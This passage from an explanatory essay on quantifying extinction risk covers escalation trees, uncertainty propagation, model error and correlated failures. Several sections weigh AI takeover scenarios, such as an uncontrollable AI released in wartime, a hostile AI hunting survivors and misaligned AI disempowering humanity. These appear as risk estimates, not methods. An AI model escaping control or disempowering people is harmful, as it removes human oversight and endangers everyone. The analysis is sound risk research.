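or about one in 5,000. With 800 groups the chance for each would have to reach 99% to give a similar total. Her best guess is that extinction becomes more likely than not somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000 survivors, before allowing for ruined infrastructure or a changed climate. At that size, trouble growing food and ordinary natural disasters might finish off the remaining groups.

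Clare used this reasoning to estimate a roughly one in 10,000 chance that a great-power war leads to extinction through a later, unrelated disaster. He argues that civilisation would probably recover fairly quickly after most wars, so the vulnerable period would be short.

The calculation assumes that the groups live or die independently, but some kinds of catastrophe would threaten them all at once. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a common threat that raises each group's chance of dying out from 90% to 99%. If that threat occurs, all 80 groups die out with probability 0.99⁸⁰, or 45%, so the overall chance rises from 0.02% to about 4.5%. A ten-year winter might be such a threat, though it would be milder in some places than in others. A hostile AI that searched for survivors would be a much clearer example. This is a good reason to think P(E|A) is far larger than P(E|H), whatever the exact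 numbers.

Rodriguez's guesses also show that knowing at least 95% of people have died does little to narrow the chance of extinction. One calculation that turned them into probabilities put that chance at 25% to 55%, depending on the damage to infrastructure and climate. For losses between 10% and 95%, it gave only 0.04% to 2%. But the calculation interpolated linearly between a few points and assumed that every death toll between 95% and 100% was equally likely. Under that assumption, there is only a 0.02% chance that fewer than 80,000 people survive. So if extinction is improbable above 80,000 survivors, as Rodriguez believes, its probability should be close to zero, though it could be close to one if something is actively hunting survivors. A modeller needs a reason to expect particular death tolls, which requires specifying the cause of the catastrophe.

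### Losing control of AI after a war

In the other ending, a government at war releases an AI system that nobody can control. There are hardly any estimates of how likely this is. Joseph Carlsmith's 5% estimate for an AI takeover by 2070 is not conditional on a war. The tournament also had no question about this chain, and because it counted only deaths, its estimates exclude permanent disempowerment.

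Clare comes closest, with a model of existential risk from great-power war that includes a branch for weapons not yet invented. He thinks such weapons are more likely than not to appear, and estimates that states would use them in 30% to 70% of great-power wars and that 0.5% to 25% of those cases would lead to an existential catastrophe. If the chance of invention is 50%, the probability of existential catastrophe through this branch, given a war, is between 0.08% and 8.8%, a range of more than a factor of 100. This branch accounts for more than 99% of the total risk in his model but has the least evidence behind it. It covers any new weapon, and Clare doesn't say how much of the risk comes from AI.

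In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord estimated a one-in-six risk of existential catastrophe over the following century and attributed about a tenth of it to great-power war. War therefore adds roughly 1.7 percentage points, far more than the 0.1% he gave to nuclear war as a direct cause. If all of that came from wars that happen, and the chance of one is 35%, as Clare estimates, each war would add about 5 percentage points of existential risk. Some of the 1.7 points may come from tension short of war, which can speed up a dangerous arms race, and the figure per war would then be lower. Clare's total for risk due to great-power war, 1% to 2% by 2100, is close to Ord's, but both rest largely on judgement, so their agreement may be weak evidence for either figure.

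An analyst can estimate the chance of extinction after an AI escapes control by working backward from a question that the tournament's organisers asked participants afterwards. Hadshar reports that superforecasters gave extinction by 2100 a 1% chance if artificial general intelligence arrives by 2070, and AI experts gave it 6%. If extinction in those futures happens only through an AI that escapes control, and the chance of escape is 10%, then the chance of extinction given an escape is 10% for the superforecasters and 60% for the experts. If the chance of escape were 20%, both figures would halve.

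A release in wartime could be more dangerous than the escapes these forecasters had in mind, since the system might already control weapons and its engineers would have had little time to test it. It could also be less dangerous, because the war might have destroyed many of the data centres, power stations and chip factories that the AI would need. Nobody seems to have estimated the net effect. Until someone does, a range as wide as 10% to 60% is defensible for this branch, and the analyst should report the total with and without it.

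## Multiplying uncertain steps

Most steps in an escalation tree have a range of plausible values. The chance that an AI attack leads to war might be 3% or 30%, depending on the multiplier, and the chance of extinction after an AI escapes control might be 10% or 60%. An analyst who multiplies the middle of each range gets a single number with no range. Multiplying all the low ends and then all the high ends gives a range, but it is far too wide if the errors in different steps are unrelated.

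### Four uncertain steps

Suppose a chain has four steps, and an analyst gives each a median estimate of 10% with a 90% range from 3% to 33%. The analyst therefore sees a 5% chance that the right figure is below 3% and a 5% chance that it is above 33%. Both ends of the range differ from the median by a factor of about 3.3, so a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the probability follows a bell curve, fits well.

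The medians multiply to 0.1⁴, or 0.01%. The low ends multiply to 0.00008% and the high ends to 1.2%. But the true probability could be as high as 1.2% only if the analyst had badly underestimated nearly every step. If the errors are independent, the chance that all four true probabilities are above 33% is 0.05⁴, or one in 160,000.

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and the variances of independent quantities add. The range then follows in four steps:

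1. In a bell curve, 5% of values lie more than 1.645 standard deviations above the median. The natural logarithm of 3.3 is 1.194, so each step has a standard deviation of 1.194 / 1.645 = 0.726 on the log scale.
2. The variance of one step is 0.726² = 0.527. Four steps have a variance of 2.11 and a standard deviation of √2.11 = 1.45.
3. The upper end of the product's 90% range is 0.01% × e^(1.645 × 1.45) = 0.01% × 10.9, or 0.11%. The lower end is 0.01% / 10.9, or about 0.001%.
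4. The mean of a lognormal distribution is its median times e^(variance/2). Here that is 0.01% × e^(1.05), or about 0.03%.

The factor of uncertainty has grown from 3.3 to 10.9, which is 3.3 squared. It would have been 3.3⁴, or 119, without any cancelling between high and low errors. With nine such steps it would be 3.3³, or 36, because the spread on the log scale grows with the square root of the number of steps. (If one mistake affects several steps, the errors cancel less, and both the range and the mean are larger.)

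### Simulating the product

The formula above assumes that each step's probability follows a lognormal distribution. This can't be exactly right, because a lognormal distribution has no upper limit. In this example, about one in 1,300 values for any single step would be above 100%.

A Monte Carlo simulation works for distributions of any shape. The computer draws a random value for each step from that step's distribution, multiplies the values, and repeats this thousands of times. One run of the four-step chain might draw 6%, 21%, 8% and 14%, which multiply to 0.014%. The average of all the products estimates the mean, the middle one estimates the median, and the 90% range runs from the 5th percentile to the 95th. Barrett and colleagues simulated their nuclear war model this way, with 10,000 runs.

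Murray and colleagues use Beta distributions, which stay between 0% and 100% and can be heavily skewed in either direction. They ask each expert for a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and how confident the expert is that the true value lies between those two, then fit a distribution to the answers. Each run of their simulation takes its estimates for all the steps from a single expert.

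Simulations of skewed products need many runs. In the four-step example, the highest 5% of products account for 42% of the mean. A simulation with 1,000 runs would typically miss the true mean by about 8%, and one with 10,000 runs by about 3%.

A simulation can't correct ranges that are too narrow. Murray and colleagues warn that their method probably underestimates the total risk when extreme outcomes matter most, because their experts estimate how uncertain an average is, not how widely individual events vary. They recommend modelling extreme outcomes separately.

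### Which number to report

The mean is the right estimate of how likely extinction is. Suppose an analyst thinks the risk over a decade is equally likely to be 0.001% or 0.1%. In 200,000 possible versions of the decade, half would have the lower risk and produce one extinction on average, and half would have the higher risk and produce 100. The total is 101 in 200,000, or about 0.05%, which is the mean of the two values. The midpoint on a log scale, 0.01%, would imply only 20 extinctions.

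Expected deaths also depend on the mean probability. In the four-step chain, with 8 billion people alive, the mean gives 2.3 million expected deaths and the median gives 0.8 million. An analyst who used the median to compare this risk with others would understate it by a factor of almost three.

The median is still worth reporting because it shows what the analyst would probably find with more evidence. About 77% of the plausible values in the four-step chain are below the mean, so better evidence would most likely lower the estimate, with a small chance of raising it a great deal. Real estimates can be just as skewed. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) combined human experts' estimates of the harm from one kind of ransomware attack, and the mean was higher than at least three quarters of the simulated results.

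Their report also cites research showing that people who give a single best guess tend to give the most likely value, which differs from both the mean and the median in a skewed distribution. In the four-step chain, the most likely value for each step is 5.9%, and multiplying the four values gives 0.0012%, about one twenty-fourth of the mean for the chain. An analyst who collects only best guesses could therefore get a result that is far too low even if every guess is reasonable.

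Means are also easier to combine. If two routes to extinction can't both happen, the mean of their total risk is the sum of their means, but this generally isn't true of medians. For two routes like the four-step chain, with independent uncertainties, the median of the total is more than 0.02%, the sum of their medians.

A full report of the four-step chain would therefore be: 0.03%, with a median of 0.01% and a 90% range from 0.001% to 0.11%.

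### Froolow's reanalysis of AI risk

In 2022 a health economist who posts on the Effective Altruism Forum as Froolow argued that people who multiply point estimates have overestimated the risk from AI. He took his method from *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018), a paper on why we see no sign of alien civilisations when there are so many stars. The usual estimate of how many there are multiplies seven factors, such as the rate at which stars form and the fraction of habitable planets that develop life.

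Sandberg and colleagues first used a simplified example in which nine unknown factors, each anywhere from 0 to 0.2, multiply to give the chance of intelligent life around a star. Multiplying the midpoints gives one in a billion, which means 100 inhabited stars in a galaxy of 100 billion and practically no chance of an empty galaxy. But when they drew each factor at random from its range, the galaxy was empty 21% of the time. To estimate the number of civilisations in our own galaxy, they drew each factor from published estimates and multiplied the draws. The mean was 53 million, the median was 100, and there was a 30% chance that the expected number was below one.

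Froolow did the same with AI. He surveyed 42 readers of three websites where people often discuss AI risk, 14 of whom called themselves experts. They estimated six conditional probabilities, based on the premises Joseph Carlsmith had used to estimate the risk of an AI takeover. Froolow averaged the answers to each question and multiplied the six averages, which gave a risk of 18.7%. He then ran 5,000 simulations. In each one, he independently drew one respondent's answer to each question and multiplied the six answers.

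His headline figure was 1.6%. About half of the simulations gave a risk below 3%, and around 5% of them gave a risk of 50% or more. He concluded that we probably live in a world where the risk is low, but that it may be very high if we don't. He therefore thought funders should spend more on finding out which kind of world we live in. In his simulations, one of the most informative questions was whether a misaligned AI could gain enough power to disempower humanity.

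Readers objected to the independent draws because someone who is pessimistic about one step is often pessimistic about the others, and drawing each answer from a different person removes that correlation. One reader imagined two people whose views deserve equal weight. The first gives 10% for each of six steps, or one in a million overall, and the second gives 99% for each, or 94% overall. Their overall estimates average 47%, but a simulation that draws each step independently from the two gives an average of only 2.6%.

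Froolow's survey shows a milder version of this effect. Ten of the 42 respondents (24%) gave at least one answer below 10%. They gave 19 such answers in total, so more than a third of simulations with independent draws would include at least one, which is enough to make the whole product small.

Other readers objected to the way he averaged the results. To get his 1.6%, he converted each probability p to odds, p/(1 − p), took the geometric mean of the odds, and converted the result back to a probability. A geometric mean averages logarithms, which gives very small values much more influence. *Distributions of the Mean for Lognormally Distributed Data* gives the general rule that an average based on logarithms is never higher than the ordinary mean. The table shows how much both choices matter for the same survey.

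| How the six answers are combined | Ordinary mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| Each answer drawn from a random respondent | 9.65% | 1.6% |
| Each respondent's own answers multiplied | 17.3% | 2.3% |

Froolow took the geometric mean of odds across the possible worlds in his simulation, which gives the wrong answer for the overall risk. If a risk is equally likely to be 1% or 49%, the event happens 25% of the time, but the geometric mean of odds gives 9%. One reader pointed out that 7.6% of Froolow's simulations had a risk above 35%. Those simulations alone contribute at least 0.076 × 35%, or about 2.7%, which is more than his total. There is a reasonable case for using the geometric mean of odds when several people forecast the same event. Froolow cites evidence that it has done well in tests, and it treats 99.99% as a much stronger claim than 99%.

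Froolow replied that the shape of the distribution mattered more to him than the choice of average. That is a fair defence of his finding that many simulations gave a low risk, but it doesn't justify the 1.6% figure. Someone who accepts his survey should put the overall risk between about 10% and 17%.

Even the finding about low-risk worlds depends on a few answers. When Froolow removed the highest and lowest 10% of answers to each question, his geometric mean rose to about 7%. The simulations also treat disagreement between respondents as a spread of possible worlds. If the people who gave very low answers had misread a question, the low-risk worlds would disappear.

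### When adding uncertainty lowers an estimate

If the errors are independent, the mean of the product equals the product of the means. Replacing each mean with a distribution that has the same mean therefore doesn't change the overall probability. This holds in Froolow's data, where the arithmetic means for the six questions multiply to 9.74%, close to the simulated 9.65%. The small difference probably comes from missing answers.

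Allowing for uncertainty changes the overall probability only if the original numbers were not means, and the direction depends on whether the steps are likely or unlikely. The true probability of an unlikely step can be further above the estimate than below it. In the four-step chain, the median for each step is 10% but the mean is 13%, so allowing for uncertainty raises the answer from 0.01% to 0.03%. The probability of a likely step can be further below the estimate, which lowers the answer. Suppose an analyst's median for each of four steps is 80%, but the right figure is equally likely to be 20%, 80% or 95%. The mean is 65%, so the answer falls from 0.8⁴, or 41%, to 0.65⁴, or 18%.

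Most steps in an escalation tree are unlikely, so replacing median probabilities with full distributions will usually raise the estimate. Carlsmith's premises are mostly more likely than these steps, so doing the same with his model might lower its estimate.

Sandberg and colleagues' result was so dramatic because they estimated the chance that no stars are inhabited. In their simplified example, the expected number of inhabited stars is 100 whether or not the factors are uncertain. Uncertainty raises the chance that there are none, because it puts many inhabited stars in some possible galaxies and almost none in others. An extinction model estimates the probability of a single event rather than a count across many stars, so averaging over the uncertainty gives the answer.

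Some of Froolow's critics concluded that a distribution over probabilities adds nothing. He answered with the example of a house that might have faulty wiring. Suppose houses wired by one electrician have a 50% chance of catching fire each year, and other houses have a 1% chance. An owner who doesn't know who did the wiring might put the risk at 10%. That is the right figure for a bet, but the owner would do better to find out who the electrician was, and then either rewire the house or stop worrying. Similarly, a distribution is useful to a modeller when it represents something people could find out, such as whether two governments have a working line of communication.

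### The chance that the model is wrong

A simulation covers uncertainty about the numbers in a tree but assumes that the tree itself is right. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that this assumption limits how low a risk estimate can credibly be. The overall probability is

P(E) = P(E|model right) × P(right) + P(E|model wrong) × P(wrong).

Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion, but there is a one in a thousand chance that its argument has a serious flaw, and a one in a thousand chance of the catastrophe if it does. The chance that the argument is flawed and the catastrophe happens is then one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. If the catastrophe happened, it would be far more likely that the argument was flawed than that it was sound.

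In the four-step chain, suppose the model gives 0.01%, there is a 10% chance that it is badly wrong, and extinction would have a 1% chance if it were:

P(E) = 0.01% × 0.9 + 1% × 0.1 = 0.009% + 0.1% = 0.109%.

The total probability is eleven times the model's estimate, and more than 90% of it comes from the possibility that the model is wrong. The table gives the total under other assumptions.

| Chance the model is wrong | Extinction 0.1% likely if so | Extinction 1% likely if so | Extinction 5% likely if so |
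|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.011% | 0.020% | 0.060% |
| 10% | 0.019% | 0.109% | 0.509% |
| 30% | 0.037% | 0.307% | 1.507% |

Using the mean of 0.03% instead of 0.01% would add less than 0.02 percentage points to any of these totals. If there is at least a 10% chance that the model is wrong, the analyst's view of what happens in that case usually affects the total more than everything in the tree.

Ord and colleagues collect evidence that errors are common. One study estimated that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if all papers were scrutinized as closely as those in top journals. Many flawed papers are never retracted. Another study found errors in about 11% of statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*. Audits of spreadsheets in everyday use found errors in about 88% of them.

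"Probing the Improbable" divides an argument into its theory, its model and its calculations, because each can fail separately. The American nuclear test Castle Bravo, in 1954, was a model failure. The designers understood the physics but left out a reaction involving lithium-7, and the explosion was 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. In an escalation tree, the underlying theory of deterrence might be wrong, the tree might lack an important branch, or someone might have entered a yearly rate where the formula needed a probability for the whole decade. If there is a 95% chance that the theory is adequate, an 80% chance that the tree is adequate given the theory, and a 95% chance that the arithmetic is right, the chance that all three hold is 72%. The chance that at least one fails is then 28%, so the table's 30% row is more realistic than its 1% row.

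One influential safety analysis put the chance that an American particle collider would create a dangerous form of matter at less than two in a billion a year, using an argument with about 30 steps. Ord and colleagues calculate that even a one in 10,000 chance of error per step would give a 0.3% chance of an error somewhere. After the collider had been running for five years, other researchers found a gap in the argument. Their corrected estimate of the risk was even lower, so the gap made the original estimate less trustworthy but had not made it too low. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) applies the same reasoning to how courts should treat such experiments. A physicist had put the chance of disaster from one of them at less than 10⁻⁴⁰.

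One objection is that a flawed model could overestimate the risk as easily as underestimate it. Ord and colleagues answer that if the estimate is extremely low, almost any other value is higher. That argument works well for an estimate of one in a billion but less well for one in 10,000. For example, a tree that left out several exits would have overestimated the risk, and the chance of extinction given that kind of mistake could be below 0.01%. The analyst therefore needs a reason to choose 1% over a much smaller figure. A sensible starting point is the estimate they would have given before building the tree, which might be the superforecasters' 0.38% for extinction from AI by 2100, reduced to fit the period and routes that the tree covers.

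The argument matters much less for large estimates. If the model gives 10%, a one in 1,000 chance that it is wrong barely changes the estimate. Most steps in an escalation tree have probabilities large enough for this to apply, so the correction belongs on the final product and not on every step.

An analyst can reduce the chance of error by having somebody else build a second model. If each model has a 10% chance of being wrong, independently of the other, the chance that both are wrong is 1%. Two escalation trees that use the same war statistics and forecasting tournament are much less independent. Ord and colleagues also suggest testing a model on smaller and more frequent events. A nuclear escalation tree can't show how often humanity goes extinct, but it implies how often crises and serious false alarms should happen, and an analyst can compare those rates with the historical record.

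## Allowing for causes and errors that the steps share

The final range for the four-step chain assumed that the errors in its estimates were unrelated. Many of them are related, and so are many of the events. Events can share a cause, such as high tension between two governments that makes both a false accusation and a war more likely. Estimates can share an error, as when an analyst takes two probabilities from the same mistaken forecast. People call both of these "correlation", but either can occur without the other. An analyst who knew every probability exactly would still have to allow for tension, and one flawed study could distort the estimates for two unconnected events.

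Miralles-Dolz, Gray and colleagues (2022) describe shared causes and shared errors as two levels of dependence in *Correlated Boolean Operators for Uncertainty Logic*. They show that either level can greatly change the result of a fault tree, and say that analysts usually assume the estimates are independent without checking.

### A fragile world and a robust one

Suppose an AI attack leads to nuclear war only if the attacked country blames the wrong state, talks between the two sides fail, and a leader mistakes a false alarm for a missile launch. There is a 20% chance that the world is fragile, with hostile governments that have few ways to communicate, and an 80% chance that it is robust. Each of the three events has a 50% chance in a fragile world and a 5% chance in a robust one, whether or not the others have happened.

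The overall chance of each event is 0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 5%, or 14%. An analyst who asked about each event separately would get 14% three times and multiply to get 0.27%. The true probability is

0.2 × 0.5³ + 0.8 × 0.05³ = 2.5%,

which is nine times higher. The table follows 10,000 possible worlds through the three events.

| | Fragile worlds | Robust worlds | Total | Share of the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
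| At the start | 2,000 | 8,000 | 10,000 | |
| Wrong state blamed | 1,000 | 400 | 1,400 | 14% |
| Talks also fail | 500 | 20 | 520 | 37% |
| False alarm also believed | 250 | 1 | 251 | 48% |

The last column contains the conditional probabilities that the multiplication rule requires, and their product, 14% × 37% × 48%, is again 2.5%. The probabilities rise because each event is evidence that the world is fragile. The chance of a fragile world goes from 20% at the start to 71% after the false accusation and 96% after the talks fail, so the analyst should use a probability close to 50% for the third event.

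None of these events causes another, so a high conditional probability doesn't prove that one step leads to the next. In a real crisis, a false accusation would probably also make talks harder. The conditional probability should then include both this effect and what the accusation reveals about the world.

A crisis that ends peacefully can be a reason to raise the estimate for the next one. If the government blames the wrong state but the talks succeed, the chance that the world is fragile falls from 71% to 57%, which is still almost three times the original 20%.

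The correction depends mainly on how much the shared cause changes the chance of each step. Suppose each event's chance were 20% in a fragile world and 12.5% in a robust one. Its overall chance would still be 14%, but the joint probability would be only 0.32%, close to the naive 0.27%. The correction also grows with the number of steps. With six such events at the original 50% and 5%, the joint probability would be 0.31%, about 400 times the naive answer.

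A weak-looking correlation can therefore matter. For two events, Miralles-Dolz and colleagues use the formula

P(A and B) = P(A)P(B) + ρ√(P(A)(1 − P(A))P(B)(1 − P(B))),

where ρ is the correlation coefficient. Any two events in the fragile-world example have a correlation of 0.27, which many people would consider modest. It raises the chance of both from 2.0% to 5.2%. When two events are rare, the product of their probabilities is tiny, so even a small added term can dominate the result.

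### Safeguards that fail together

Reactor engineers face the same problem, which they call common-cause failure. Two or more components fail from one cause because they share something, such as their design, location or maintenance, that exposes them all to it. A flood can disable every pump in a basement, and a technician who misreads a manual can make the same mistake on each one.

Suppose a reactor has ten backup pumps, any one of which is enough, and each has a 1% chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail is 0.01¹⁰, or one in 100 billion billion. Suppose instead that one in every hundred pump failures has a cause that disables all ten. The chance of losing all of them is then at least 1% of 1%, or one in 10,000. Three pumps would be almost as safe as ten, because the shared cause would account for nearly all the risk in both cases.

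The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) reviewed such failures in American reactors from 1980 to 1995, and warns that they can be a major cause of failure in systems with many backups. When inspectors find a fault in one component that could also have affected its backups, NRC analysts raise the estimated chance of a common-cause failure across the whole group. They find that this adjustment often accounts for a substantial part of the fault's importance. They treat one failure as evidence about the others, which is also why the chance of a fragile world rose after the false accusation.

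The exits in an escalation tree can fail together, as the pumps can. Two governments might communicate through a hotline, their embassies, their military commanders or a neutral country. An analyst who gives each channel a 10% chance of failing and multiplies the four probabilities gets a one in 10,000 chance of losing them all. But an AI attack that disabled the telephone network might cut three of the channels at once, and the fourth might depend on ministers who couldn't travel because air traffic control had also failed.

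Institutions that share AI models or decision procedures can also share their errors, as Sienicki and Sienicki point out. If several ministries consult the same AI model during a crisis, their agreement is much weaker evidence than it appears. An analyst should therefore check what the exits depend on before treating each as a separate chance to stop the war.

### One unknown number used twice

In 1981 the reactor risk analysts Apostolakis and Kaplan described a different kind of link, in which estimates share errors. Even if the failures of two similar pumps in a plant have no common cause, the analyst estimates both failure rates from the same records. If those records make one estimate too low, they make the other too low as well.

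Let p be the unknown failure rate of both pumps. For any given p, the chance that both fail is p². The analyst doesn't know p and has to average p² over its possible values:

mean of p² = (mean of p)² + variance of p.

Suppose p is equally likely to be 0% or 20%, so its mean and standard deviation are both 10%. The chance that both pumps fail is then equally likely to be 0% or 4% (20% × 20%), which averages 2%. The formula gives the same answer, 0.01 + 0.01. Multiplying the means gives only 1% (0.10 × 0.10), so the shared uncertainty doubles the result even though the pumps fail independently.

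Deng (2018) explains the effect with Jensen's inequality. When a function curves upwards, as p² does, its average is higher than its value at the average of p. The gap grows when the analyst multiplies by the same uncertain probability more times. With three pumps, the same two-point uncertainty makes the answer four times the naive product. A lognormal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation would make it eight times the naive product, because its longer upper tail raises the average of p³ more.

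This result applies to the four-step chain from the previous section, where each step had a median of 10% and a 90% range from 3% to 33%. The table compares separate errors with errors that the steps share. Any simulated value above 100% counts as 100%.

| Errors in the four steps | Median | Mean | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| All separate | 0.01% | 0.03% | 0.001% to 0.11% |
| Half of each step's variance shared | 0.01% | 0.13% | 0.0002% to 0.44% |
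| All shared | 0.01% | 0.5% | 0.00008% to 1.2% |

The median does not change, but the mean rises about seventeenfold from the first row to the last. If all the errors are shared, multiplying the low ends together and the high ends together does give the correct range. Fully separate and fully shared errors are both unrealistic for an escalation model. An analyst's mistakes about a government's temper and about the food supply after a war are probably separate, but mistakes about how leaders behave under pressure could affect three steps in a row.

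The effect is often small for a whole reactor. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) found that it raised the estimated frequency of core damage by less than 10% in several sample models. A plant's total is the sum of many accident sequences, most of which don't use the same uncertain number twice. But the effect can be large in the sequences that do, such as those in which several valves rupture at once.

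EPRI also shows that the answer depends strongly on the width of the uncertainty. If two estimates share a 90% range from a tenth of the median to ten times the median, the sequences that use both must make up less than about 2% of the total risk to keep the effect below 10%. An escalation tree for extinction is unlikely to meet this condition, because almost all its risk comes from multiplying several wide ranges, many of which have the same few sources.

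Wilson and Hunt (2000) dispute the standard correction. They argue that reactor analysts misunderstand which data count as correlated, and that the theory overestimates the risk even when used as intended. They consider it more realistic to treat the data as uncorrelated, and say that this is still cautious.

The chance that two pumps both fail depends on what the spread in p represents, even when the distribution of p is the same. Suppose that either every pump of this type fails 0% of the time or every pump fails 20% of the time, and that the two possibilities are equally likely. The pumps then share one unknown rate, and the chance of a double failure is 2%. Suppose instead that a factory makes equal numbers of pumps with each failure rate, and the plant receives two at random. The two pumps' rates are then independent, so the chance is 1%.

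Analysts building escalation models must also decide whether to draw uncertain error rates separately or together. For example, an alarm might reach a president only if two crews fail to recognise it as false, with both error rates estimated from the same Cold War records. If the spread in the estimate reflects differences between individual crews, the analyst should draw the two rates separately. If it reflects ignorance of how well any modern crew would perform, both crews should get the same draw. Ignorance probably accounts for more of the spread in most steps that depend on human decisions in an unprecedented crisis, so steps whose rates come from the same records should usually share a draw.

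### Links between routes

Shared causes raise the probability of a chain because every step in it has to happen, but they lower the probability of an outcome that any one of several routes could bring about. Suppose two routes to the same end each have a 10% chance of succeeding. If they are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9², or 19%. If they always occur together, it is 10%, because the second route never succeeds when the first fails.

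The effect of a shared error depends on the model's structure in the same way. If two routes have the same unknown probability p and are otherwise independent, the chance that at least one occurs is 2p − p². If p is equally likely to be 0% or 20%, that chance averages 18%, one percentage point below the 19% for two independent routes with a probability of 10% each.

An escalation model usually has several routes, each a chain of events, so both effects are present. For example, two routes might each need three events, with each event having a 50% chance in a fragile world and a 5% chance in a robust one. Within either world, the six events are independent.

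- Multiplying 14% three times for each route, and treating the routes as independent, gives 0.55%.
- Using the correct 2.5% for each route, but still treating the routes as independent, gives 4.96%.
- Allowing for the state of the world throughout gives 4.7%.

The link within the chains raised the answer ninefold, while the link between the routes lowered it by about a twentieth. This imbalance is typical when the probabilities are small. Overlap between two routes can at most halve the total, and overlap between five can at most cut it to a fifth, but a shared cause can make a long chain several orders of magnitude more likely. Ignoring shared causes throughout a tree will therefore usually make its answer too low.

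Some steps make others less likely, however. A war that destroys data centres leaves less computing power for an uncontrolled AI system, and a government that has lost electricity may be unable to fight abroad. Multiplying the steps' overall probabilities would then overestimate the probability of the whole chain. Two events that each have a 10% chance might never happen together, although multiplying their probabilities gives 1%.

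Shared causes also affect exits from escalation. If any one of three safeguards can stop a war, shared weaknesses make it more likely that all three fail. If a ceasefire needs two things, such as a working line of communication and leaders willing to use it, a condition that favours both makes the ceasefire more likely. The analyst therefore has to check whether each outcome needs every event or only one.

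### Forecasters who rely on the same arguments

Averaging many forecasts reduces only the errors that differ between people, because one person's overestimate offsets another's underestimate. Suppose the right figure for some step is 2%, but forty forecasters have all read a persuasive, mistaken article that leads readers to about 6%. Their own judgement moves some down to 3% and others up to 12%. The average will still be near 6%, even if more readers of the article are added.

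Let r be the share of the variance in each forecaster's error that comes from the common source. The average of n forecasts then has a variance of

σ² × (r + (1 − r)/n),

where σ² is the variance of one forecaster's error. Adding people shrinks the second term but never touches the first. The group is worth as much as n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent forecasters. If r were 0.5, the 89 superforecasters in the 2022 tournament would be worth about two independent people. If r were 0.2, they would be worth about five. Nobody has measured r for forecasts of extinction, and these values are only illustrations, but superforecasters often discuss their forecasts with one another and many of the tournament's experts came from one intellectual movement.

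Published estimates can share errors even when their conclusions differ. Clare's and Grilo's estimates of the risk of an extinction-level war differ by nine orders of magnitude, but both start from records of wars since 1816. If those records are a poor guide to wars between nuclear powers, both estimates are less reliable.

AI models used as forecasters can also share errors. Murray and colleagues explore using them as estimators because few people know both AI and the relevant field of risk, and they first compare the models' answers with those of human experts. Asking one model a hundred times can average out the randomness in its answers, but not a mistake it learned in training. Using several models may help only a little if their developers trained them on much of the same text.

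The best way to find shared sources is to read the reasons forecasters wrote down. Suppose thirty forecasters give a step a probability of 6% on average because of research on nuclear winter, and ten give it 1% because of an argument about food stores. Averaging over people gives 4.75%, while averaging over the two arguments gives 3.5%. The average over arguments is more reasonable if most people adopted whichever argument they happened to read. If the thirty had each checked the climate research independently, their agreement would be evidence for it, and the average over people would be easier to defend. An analyst can't tell which case applies from the probabilities alone.

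### Building the links into the model

The most informative remedy is to name the shared cause and make it the first branch of the tree. In the fragile-world example, the first branch would be whether the world is fragile, with a 20% chance that it is. A critic can then see assumptions that a single conditional probability would hide, and can dispute the 20% or ask what evidence would distinguish the two worlds. In an escalation model, the usual candidates for a shared cause are the level of tension between the suspected rivals, the state of their communications, and how far officials rely on AI systems for advice.

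Jackson and colleagues note that some simpler models of cybersecurity risk treat their variables as independent or nearly independent. A Bayesian network can represent the dependencies between variables, but experts find it hard to supply well-calibrated probabilities for one.

Where the cause is too vague to name, the analyst can ask for the probabilities in sequence. The expert first estimates the chance that the government blames the wrong state, then is told to assume this has happened and estimates the chance that talks fail. For the second estimate, the expert should consider both what the accusation reveals about the two governments and how it affects them. If the answer is the same as for talks in general, the analyst should ask why. The expert may have a good reason, or may have estimated the chance for talks in general instead.

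Applying both remedies to the same cause is a mistake. In a tree that already has a branch for a fragile world, every step on that branch has a 50% chance. The figures of 14%, 37% and 48% are for a tree without such a branch, because they already account for what each event reveals about the world.

For shared errors, the remedy is to draw each shared number once in every run of the simulation and use it wherever it appears. NRC guidance for reactors describes the procedure:

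1. Find the steps whose probabilities come from the same data.
2. Put them in a group with a single distribution.
3. In each run, draw one value from that distribution and use it for every step in the group.
4. Multiply along the chain as usual, and repeat.

The NRC warns that this correction does not account for common-cause failures, and that correcting for common-cause failures does not replace it, so a model needs both. It also warns against discarding unlikely sequences before correcting their probabilities, because some may look negligible only without the correction. The same caution applies to pruning an escalation tree. A cut-off of 1% would have removed the fragile-world chain, which had a naive probability of 0.27% but a real probability of 2.5%.

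Taking the estimates for every step in a run from one expert preserves that person's optimism or pessimism across the steps, but it doesn't account for an error that all the experts share. The analyst can represent that error by adding one random draw to each run that moves all the estimates up or down together. The width of the distribution for this draw is a judgement, and a poor choice will give a poor range of results, but leaving the draw out assumes that the experts share no errors.

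Sometimes the analyst knows too little about how the steps are linked to do any of this, and can only calculate limits on the chance that they all happen. That chance can't exceed the chance of the least likely step, so if three steps each have a 14% chance, the chance of all three is between zero and 14%. Miralles-Dolz and colleagues calculated such limits for a pressure tank with six components. The tank's chance of failure was between 0.0030% and 0.0041% if the component failures were assumed to be independent, and between 0.0025% and 0.019% with no assumption about how they were linked.

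When the analysis also allowed for more uncertainty about some of the components, assuming independence gave at least a 97% chance that the tank met a safety limit of 0.01%. Without that assumption, the chance could be anywhere from 0% to 100%. The bounds from an escalation model would be much wider than those for a tank, whose parts engineers can test, and would rarely settle a decision. But they do show how much of a precise-looking answer comes from assuming that the steps are unrelated.

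## Testing whether splitting into steps has biased the answer

Even if an analyst allows for every shared cause, the answer can still depend on how many steps the tree has. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher known for arguing that advanced AI would kill everyone, calls this error the multiple-stage fallacy. People list the stages an outcome has to pass through, give each a moderate probability and multiply. They can get a small number for almost any outcome, including outcomes that later happen.

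### Silver's six stages

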